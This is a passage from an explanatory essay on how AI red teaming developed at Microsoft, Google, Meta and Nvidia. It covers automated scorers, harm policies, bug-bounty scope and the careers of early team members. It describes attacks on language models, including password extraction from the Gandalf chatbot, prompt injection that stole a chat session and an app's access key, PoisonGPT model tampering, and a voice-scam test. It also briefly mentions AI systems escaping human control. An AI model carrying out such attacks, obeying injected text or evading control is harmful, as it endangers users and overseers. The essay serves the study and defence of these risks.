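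Automation makes this many runs possible, but someone or something has to judge the answers. Running 1,000 prompts 150 times each would produce 150,000 answers. At 30 seconds each, one person would need 1,250 hours to judge them, or about 31 working weeks.

Microsoft's red team tested an image generator for gender bias. The testers played ordinary users and wrote prompts that mentioned people, such as "a secretary" and "a boss", without giving their gender. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the gender of the people in the images by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues show four images from a prompt about a secretary talking to a boss, but don't report the total for each gender.

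Fifty images are enough to show a strong bias. If the generator chose men and women with equal probability, about 97% of such tests would produce between 18 and 32 women, so a result of 45 women out of 50 secretaries would be very unlikely by chance. The true share of women could still be anywhere from about 79% to 96%.

The numbers also don't show what share of the secretaries should be men. One person might expect half, while another might accept the proportion in actual offices. A secretary can be a woman, so no single image is wrong. Testers can therefore find a failure only by comparing the whole set of images with a standard somebody has chosen.

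### Who decides what is harmful?

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that judging harm requires a detailed policy covering a wide range of situations. They were still writing one for chatbots that talk to people in distress, with help from experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. The draft policy describes situations to test, such as a user who has lost a relative, gives examples of acceptable and risky replies, and ranks the possible effects on the user by severity. Without such guidance, two testers might disagree about whether the same reply is harmful.

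PyRIT's scorers apply a policy automatically. The tester writes instructions for a language model, which answers a question about each reply or grades it on a scale. For Phi-3, the team gave the scorer different instructions for each area of harm.

These judges can make mistakes even when the right answer is known. Lopez Munoz and colleagues tried PyRIT on Gandalf, an online game in which players try to get a secret password from a chatbot whose defences get stronger over ten levels. They report that OpenAI's GPT-4o, which wrote the attacks, extracted the passwords for levels 1 to 4.

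The transcripts for levels 2 and 3 are less clear. On level 3, the chatbot left out the second E when it spelled the password, WAVELENGTH. In one conversation on level 2, it only listed the letters in POTENTIAL and left out the second T. The judge, which was deciding whether a reply seemed to contain a password, counted both replies as successes. A human player could easily have guessed both words, so the chatbot had leaked its secret, but a simple comparison with the correct word would have marked both attacks as failures.

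Bullwinkel and colleagues find that language models are good at simple judgements, such as whether a reply contains hate speech or explicit sexual content. They are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine, cybersecurity and chemical or biological weapons. The red team has had to ask specialists about replies that neither its own staff nor a model could evaluate.

This casts some doubt on the Phi-3 results, because the test's categories included cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Lopez Munoz and colleagues describe using language models to score the answers and don't mention any check by specialists. The fall in hate speech is therefore easier to trust than any fall in dangerous answers about chemistry.

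A judge's mistakes can also hide progress. Suppose that 10 of a model's 1,000 answers are harmful, and that the judge catches 90% of harmful answers but also flags 2% of harmless ones. It will flag about 29 answers, of which 9 are harmful and 20 are harmless. If the developers then cut the number of harmful answers to 5, the judge will flag about 24. Its count will have fallen by only about a sixth, even though the number of harmful answers has halved. A team can reduce this problem by having people check a sample of the answers, including some that the judge passed.

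### The catalogues

The tools for describing attacks changed less than the tools for carrying them out. By December 2021 the 2020 threat matrix had become MITRE ATLAS. In November 2023, MITRE (2023) and Microsoft added attacks on generative AI, with three new case studies from that year:

- An attacker could use a malicious website to take control of a ChatGPT session through a plugin and steal the conversation.
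- MathGPT, an app that answered maths questions with GPT-3, let an attacker obtain its access key through prompt injection. The attacker could then have used GPT-3 at the app's expense.
- In a demonstration called PoisonGPT, researchers altered a language model so that it gave false facts, then uploaded it to a public model-sharing site.

All three cases fit a catalogue of how intruders behave. In two, the intruder uses prompt injection to steal something. In the third, the intruder tampers with a model, which was already a concern in 2020. None involves a user who receives a harmful answer by accident.

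Microsoft's red team found MITRE's ATLAS catalogue less useful for cases such as the image-bias test. Bullwinkel and colleagues could give that test only the ATLAS code for reaching a model through its programming interface, which covers how the testers got access but nothing about stereotypes. MITRE said in 2023, however, that its partners had begun to share incidents involving fairness, reliability and safety as well as security.

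In January 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that treats predictive AI, which includes classifiers, separately from generative AI. It lists evasion under predictive AI, prompt injection under generative AI, and poisoning under both. Red teams' methods divided in broadly the same way.

### What Google would pay for

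Many companies run a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. In October 2023 Google published rules on which flaws in its AI products would qualify.

| Type of attack | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt attacks | A hidden injection that changes a victim's account | A jailbreak or false answer in the user's own session |
| Training-data extraction | Recovering sensitive, non-public data | Recovering public or harmless data |
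| Backdoors and poisoning | Attacks in which the model's output changes a victim's account or data | Attacks without that effect |
| Misclassification | Reliably fooling a security control for malicious purposes | A wrong label that leads to no plausible harm |
| Model theft | Copying the exact design or weights of a confidential model | An approximate copy, or a copy of a model that isn't confidential |

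Google's rules exclude much of what made red teaming famous in 2023. Many of the flaws that contestants found at DEF CON, such as wrong sums and false news reports, would not have qualified. Google had a separate channel for reporting such content, so the exclusion doesn't mean it ignored jailbreaks.

The rules were also strict about older attacks. If Pearce and Landers had attacked a Google spam filter, their copy of it would not have earned a reward, because it was only approximate. The malicious emails that got past the real filter probably would have earned one, because they fooled a security control.

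Google didn't explain each exclusion, but most of the qualifying flaws cause damage that an outsider can demonstrate. A bounty program needs such rules because the company and the hacker have to agree on whether a flaw earns a payment. Someone who gets a chatbot to write something offensive in his own session hasn't harmed another user's account, and he and the company could disagree about how offensive the text was.

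This approach leaves out some serious harms, such as dangerous advice that a distressed user receives in his own session. Bullwinkel and colleagues think it is probably worse when an ordinary user gets harmful content by accident than when an attacker gets it on purpose. A company that looked only at its bounty reports would miss these cases.

### Does all of this count as red teaming?

Under the narrow definition that Google's security staff use, the Microsoft operation that used injections to steal private user data was red teaming, because the testers pursued an attacker's goal from start to finish. Sending thousands of prompts to a Copilot product was adversarial testing, even though a red team did it. The image-bias test is harder to classify because it had no attacker.

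In August 2023, Microsoft described AI red teaming as an "umbrella term" for looking for both security failures and responsible-AI harms. A single team that covers both can notice when a security weakness leads to harmful content. But such a broad term also lets a company promise to red-team a product without telling customers what it will do.

In their 2024 survey of red teaming for generative AI, Feffer and colleagues found that the purpose of an exercise was often vague, and that organisations differed in what they tested, who did the testing and what they reported. They warned that presenting red teaming as an answer to every risk came close to "security theater", meaning measures that look reassuring but do little.

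Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledged scepticism in 2025 about whether red teaming worked. They responded in part by distinguishing it from safety benchmarking, in which testers give every model the same fixed set of questions and compare the scores. A benchmark takes less work and makes models easy to compare, but it can measure only harms that somebody has already thought of. A red team can look for new harms and adapt its tests to the product. At Microsoft, other teams run the standard benchmarks.

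The best example is a test of whether a language model could run telephone scams. The red team wrote a prompt that assured the model nobody would be hurt and explained several persuasion techniques. It then connected the model to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software so that the model could talk to a victim. A benchmark that only checked the model's written answers would not have revealed that the whole system could work. The team didn't report trying it on the public, so the test shows that such a scam was technically possible but not how many people would believe it.

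The line between red teaming and benchmarking is less clear in practice. Lopez Munoz and colleagues say that the red team used PyRIT to benchmark Phi-3 against other companies' open models in the same 15 categories. The team wrote its own prompts, but it then sent them to several models and compared the scores, much as a benchmarking team would.

The distinction also doesn't resolve the complaint about reporting. Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that organisations need a standard way to report their methods and findings, and offer, as a start, their own scheme for describing attacks. Their paper includes five case studies but gives the number of attempts only for the image-bias test, and it gives no success rates.

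## Which staff carried over?

Public sources clearly document the careers of four members of the early AI red teams into the years of chat products. Two stayed with their companies and two left. Will Pearce, who wrote Counterfit, left Microsoft before it released PyRIT. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who announced Counterfit with him in 2021, was still leading Microsoft's red team in 2026.

| Person | Early work | Later work |
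|---|---|---|
| Ram Shankar Siva Kumar | Founded Microsoft's AI red team | Still led it in July 2026 |
| Cristian Canton Ferrer | Worked on deepfakes in Facebook's AI red team | Led the team in 2023, when Meta tested Llama 2 |
| Will Pearce | Led AI red teaming in Microsoft's Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning group | Joined Nvidia's AI red team by 2022 and later left |
| Hyrum Anderson | Principal architect of the same Microsoft group | Worked at the security company Robust Intelligence by early 2023 |

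Four people are too small a sample to estimate what share of the early staff carried over. They are also not typical, because all four held senior posts, gave talks or interviews, and published papers. A more junior engineer could have learned to test chatbots, moved to another department or resigned without anyone outside the company noticing.

### The founder's new job

Siva Kumar (2026) still gave the AI Red Team as his affiliation in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. SBS's *GPT 해킹 사건은 '라이트 형제' 순간…전세 사기에 AI 악용될 수도*, a Korean news report from the same month, reports that he joined Microsoft in 2013. He had therefore worked there for about five years before founding the team. *Ram Shankar Siva Kumar*, a biography from NACD, an association of company directors, also credits him with founding the 2020 threat matrix.

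He stayed with the same employer, but his work changed a good deal. He told CSO in *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) that in 2019 he would have described his job as imitating hostile states and other advanced attackers. His team now also imitates "a teenager with a potty mouth", someone with no technical training but plenty of time and imagination. According to CSO, curious users of this sort discovered many of the most significant jailbreaks.

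He still planned tests in a way that a security red team would recognise. In 2023 he told Shrivastava that his group first collected information about current cyberthreats from Microsoft's threat intelligence staff, then worked with the company's other red teams to decide which weaknesses to attack and how.

Siva Kumar is also the clearest link between the staff behind Counterfit and those behind PyRIT. He told Shrivastava that his team had written "janky scripts" to speed up its own work and wanted to share the result with other security professionals. Three years later he told a similar story about PyRIT in El País' *Neurocientíficos, militares y hasta un preso* (2026). But speaking for both tools doesn't mean he wrote the code for either.

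Gary Lopez and Amanda Minnich, the first two names on the PyRIT paper, are among the 26 people credited on the 2025 review of Microsoft's tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues. Pearce, Anderson and Nyström are not, though Nyström, who worked with Siva Kumar on the 2020 interviews, may never have belonged to the red team. Both tools have public code repositories that show who submitted changes, but not who suggested an attack or taught a colleague to run one.

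### Pearce goes to Nvidia

Pearce came to machine learning from breaking into networks. A 2019 BSidesLV conference biography, *Will Pearce*, described him as a security consultant who mostly researched malware, Windows techniques and the use of machine learning in attacks. He worked at Silent Break Security, where he also taught a course on offensive security.

On Microsoft's podcast in 2021, he said a couple of his colleagues there were very experienced data scientists and machine-learning engineers who understood the algorithms in depth, while he knew how attacks worked and how to run an operation. He said security people tended to avoid the subject because they assumed it meant mathematics, and that he had perhaps been one of them at first.

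Swiss Cyber Storm, a security conference, listed him as a researcher on Nvidia's AI red team in 2022, so he had left Microsoft before it launched Bing Chat, and possibly before his old colleagues first saw GPT-4. It is impossible to tell from his career whether he would have had to "start all over again", as Siva Kumar said of the team.

It is unclear who founded the Nvidia team. *Introduction to the NVIDIA AI Red Team* (Pearce and Lucas, 2023) does not name a founder. A later biography, Black Hat's *Will Pearce*, describes Pearce as Nvidia's former red team lead, while Nvidia's *Will Pearce* describes him as a senior security researcher. He evidently led the team at some point, but may have taken it over from someone else.

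The introduction does show what he and Joseph Lucas thought such a team needed. They divided an assessment by skill:

- Offensive security staff gather information about the target and look for ordinary technical weaknesses.
- Machine-learning researchers handle evasion, poisoning, extraction and attacks that reveal training data.
- Responsible-AI staff examine harm and abuse.

Nvidia preferred to put offensive security professionals and data scientists on the same team or on neighbouring ones. Its own team was made up of both, much like the group Pearce had described at Microsoft two years earlier. Pearce and Lucas wrote that the two professions had learned from each other, with security professionals now contributing to academic papers and data scientists getting credit for entries in the CVE list.

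Harm and abuse needed more explanation, because many security staff had never dealt with them. Pearce and Lucas included harm and abuse in the same framework so that technical staff would think about them during an assessment and ethics staff could use the security team's tools.

Some of the practice scenarios they suggested were familiar to Pearce. In one, monitoring staff notice someone sending a well-known dataset to a company's model. Pearce and Landers had done this to Proofpoint, putting the Enron emails through its spam filter. In another, a customer asks about personal information that the company has already used to train several models. Pearce had raised a similar question about GPT-3 in 2021.

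Other examples apply his older skills to language models. In one, an intruder scans a company's internal network from the server that hosts its language model. In another, a program passes a language model's output to Python's "exec" or "eval" commands, which run text as code. An attacker who controls the output through prompt injection can then run his own code on the machine. Nvidia classed this as a weakness of both the model and the software, and recommended input validation, an ordinary security measure, as one layer of defence.

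Very few people could do this work in 2023. Daniel Rohrer, Nvidia's vice president of software security, told Shrivastava that the number of security professionals who knew how to manipulate AI systems was "vanishingly small". Siva Kumar recalled an old joke that everyone in AI red teaming would fit on a 14-foot catamaran. In a field that small, one person changing jobs can move a noticeable share of the expertise. Nvidia also gave crash courses to security engineers and to companies that relied on its chips, so the skills could reach firms that never hired anyone from the early teams.

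### Anderson keeps to the older attacks

Anderson also moved to another company but kept working with his former colleagues. He and Pearce contributed to the 2023 study of poisoned web datasets, and he and Siva Kumar wrote a book on attacking AI systems. Fortune reported that in talks about the book, the two described how Amazon's Alexa had misinterpreted a clip of a Beethoven concerto as a command to order 100 frozen pizzas.

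This is an evasion attack, the kind Anderson had studied at Microsoft, aimed at a speech recogniser. Both men were still using it as an example in August 2023, when most public interest had moved to chatbots. Anderson's later work is better evidence that the older research remained useful than that he retrained as a tester of chat models.

### Microsoft's security staff and Poursabzi's researchers

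According to Ray, Siva Kumar formed his team on the usual security model, with cybersecurity experts looking for weaknesses. Meanwhile, Forough Poursabzi led researchers from around Microsoft who were studying whether generative models could produce harmful output, either because someone provoked it on purpose or because developers had overlooked flaws when they trained and evaluated a model. The two groups combined to form a broader red team.

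Poursabzi's researchers asked how a system might hurt people when nobody was attacking it, a question the staff who simulated attacks had little reason to ask.

The groups probably joined between 2021 and August 2023, though Ray doesn't give a date. She writes that Poursabzi's studies took place as the security team was being founded, which would put them in about 2018. But the security team still concentrated on application security in 2021, and Siva Kumar told Wired that it took him time to make the case for covering both subjects. In August 2023, Microsoft publicly described a single team that did both jobs.

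Accounts of the original staff also differ. In August 2023, Microsoft described the team it had set up in 2018 as "interdisciplinary experts", whereas Ray says Siva Kumar gathered cybersecurity experts. Pearce's account may reconcile the two, because a team of network intruders and data scientists combines disciplines even if nobody on it was trained to study people.

"Joined forces" need not mean that everyone moved into one department. In July 2024 Poursabzi was still a senior program manager at Aether, Microsoft's group for AI ethics, and her name is not on the 2025 review. Her researchers may have advised the red team or lent it staff for particular projects.

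### What the newcomers could do

Ray reports that the enlarged team added a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist, among others, but does not name them. Tori Westerhoff, who directs the team's operations, studied cognitive neuroscience at Yale and has worked in national security, so Westerhoff could be both the neuroscientist and the national security specialist.

On Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation*, Westerhoff explained how she used both backgrounds. Neuroscience had helped her get into AI hacking, because attacks through a chat window involve a lot of manipulation and social engineering. People rely on mental shortcuts that a manipulator can exploit, and she found it useful to compare models to people when looking for a model's weaknesses. This is only an analogy, and she gave no example of an attack that a tester without her training would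 have missed.

In national security, she learned which industries were critical, how to explain the consequences of a failure and how to work very fast.

The need for a specialist in biological weapons is easier to show. Siva Kumar wrote in SC Media that before Microsoft releases a model to customers, his team checks that it cannot tell someone how to turn a deadly toxin into a weapon. By 2025 the team had its own specialist, who would be better able than a security engineer to judge such instructions.

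Psychologists and social scientists help test how models respond to users in distress. Siva Kumar gave the example of someone who turns to a copilot after losing a pet. Testers have to write as that person would, or they may not provoke the replies that would make the person feel worse. Siva Kumar admitted that the industry was better at handling security failures than psychological harm, because it had dealt with them for longer. Counterfit looked for a changed label, so its results didn't depend on how an output made testers feel. The 2025 review, as quoted by SecurityWeek, says testers should ask themselves, "do these outputs make me feel uncomfortable?"

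Microsoft's accounts don't describe what the linguist does, but they do cover the team's languages. The team speaks 17, including Flemish, Mongolian and Telugu, and Siva Kumar wrote that 95% of its members spoke more than one language. If he rounded in the usual way, the team had at least 19 members, since one monolingual member in a team of 18 would have made it 94%. Microsoft would not tell El País how many people are on the team.

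A tester has to know what people in a country would consider harmful, as well as speak their language. In July 2026 Siva Kumar gave reporters two Korean examples, according to SBS. A criminal might use AI to plan a fraud around "jeonse", a lease in which the tenant pays a large refundable deposit instead of monthly rent. Another might ask how to silence the shutter sound that phones in Korea must make when taking a photo. An American tester could easily think the second request was harmless.

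The team also includes military veterans, people who never finished college and, El País reports, someone who has been in prison. Microsoft presents this variety as a strength but does not connect it to particular findings. The company also has an interest in showing how broad its testing is. Its descriptions don't include the number of people from each background, so they would fit a team with one psychologist and 20 security engineers as well as a team with ten of each.

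The specialists can read only a small part of what the team produces. El País reports that the team used PyRIT to generate more than two million conversations when it tested GPT-5. Microsoft told the newspaper that only people could decide whether an answer was biased or made them uncomfortable. But the specialists could have judged most of those conversations only indirectly, for example by giving instructions to an automated scorer.

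In Briefly's *This Microsoft security team stress-tests AI for its worst-case scenarios*, an extract from a March 2026 Fast Company report, Westerhoff said her team might see anything from a single product feature to a frontier model. The team also explored risks including AI systems that escape human control, a subject in which neither Pearce's intruders nor Poursabzi's researchers had an obvious advantage.

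Microsoft has since conceded that no internal team can know all the languages, regions and specialised subjects that this work requires. In July 2026 it announced the External Red Team Alliance, which supports laboratories at 18 universities, including KAIST in South Korea. Their researchers can contribute to red teaming without joining the company.

### Meta's testers and Google's separate teams

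Meta kept the same red team leader, but most of the testers were new. Shrivastava describes Canton as both head of Facebook's AI red team and engineering lead of Responsible AI, two areas that had separate leaders at Microsoft. The internal team accounted for only about 20 of the 350 people who tested Llama 2.

Shrivastava does not say how many of the 20 had worked on the deepfake contest or the risk-a-thons. Anyone who had would already have thought about hate speech, nudity and misinformation, which the company's filters were meant to remove. The move to chat models may therefore have been a smaller change for Facebook's early staff than for Microsoft's, who had mostly been breaking into systems. Facebook's staff would still have had to learn how to get a model to produce such material instead of getting it past a filter.

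Google built its AI red team alongside its existing red team. Daniel Fabian oversaw both, but the published accounts don't show how many members of the existing team moved to the new one, or which of the new team's members came from AI research. Fabian and Rosenblatt write that the AI team has the specialised knowledge for complex attacks on models and regularly shares ideas and skills with the traditional team. Members of the traditional team could therefore contribute to attacks on AI without changing teams.

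Google also assigned work on harmful content differently from Microsoft. Its Trust and Safety staff do their own red teaming for content abuse, and Fabian's team uses their findings, along with research from Google DeepMind and reports on real attackers from Mandiant. Someone who studies abusive language would more naturally work in Trust and Safety than under Fabian, whereas at Microsoft they might be on the AI red team.

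Microsoft has also kept its AI red team separate from its conventional one. Pete Bryan, the AI team's technical lead, told CSO in 2026 that the two were working together more and more closely because of agents, which combine the risks of ordinary software with those of AI. He said neither team could deal with agents alone. Someone testing an agent may need to know both how an intruder moves through a network and how a conversation can mislead a model.
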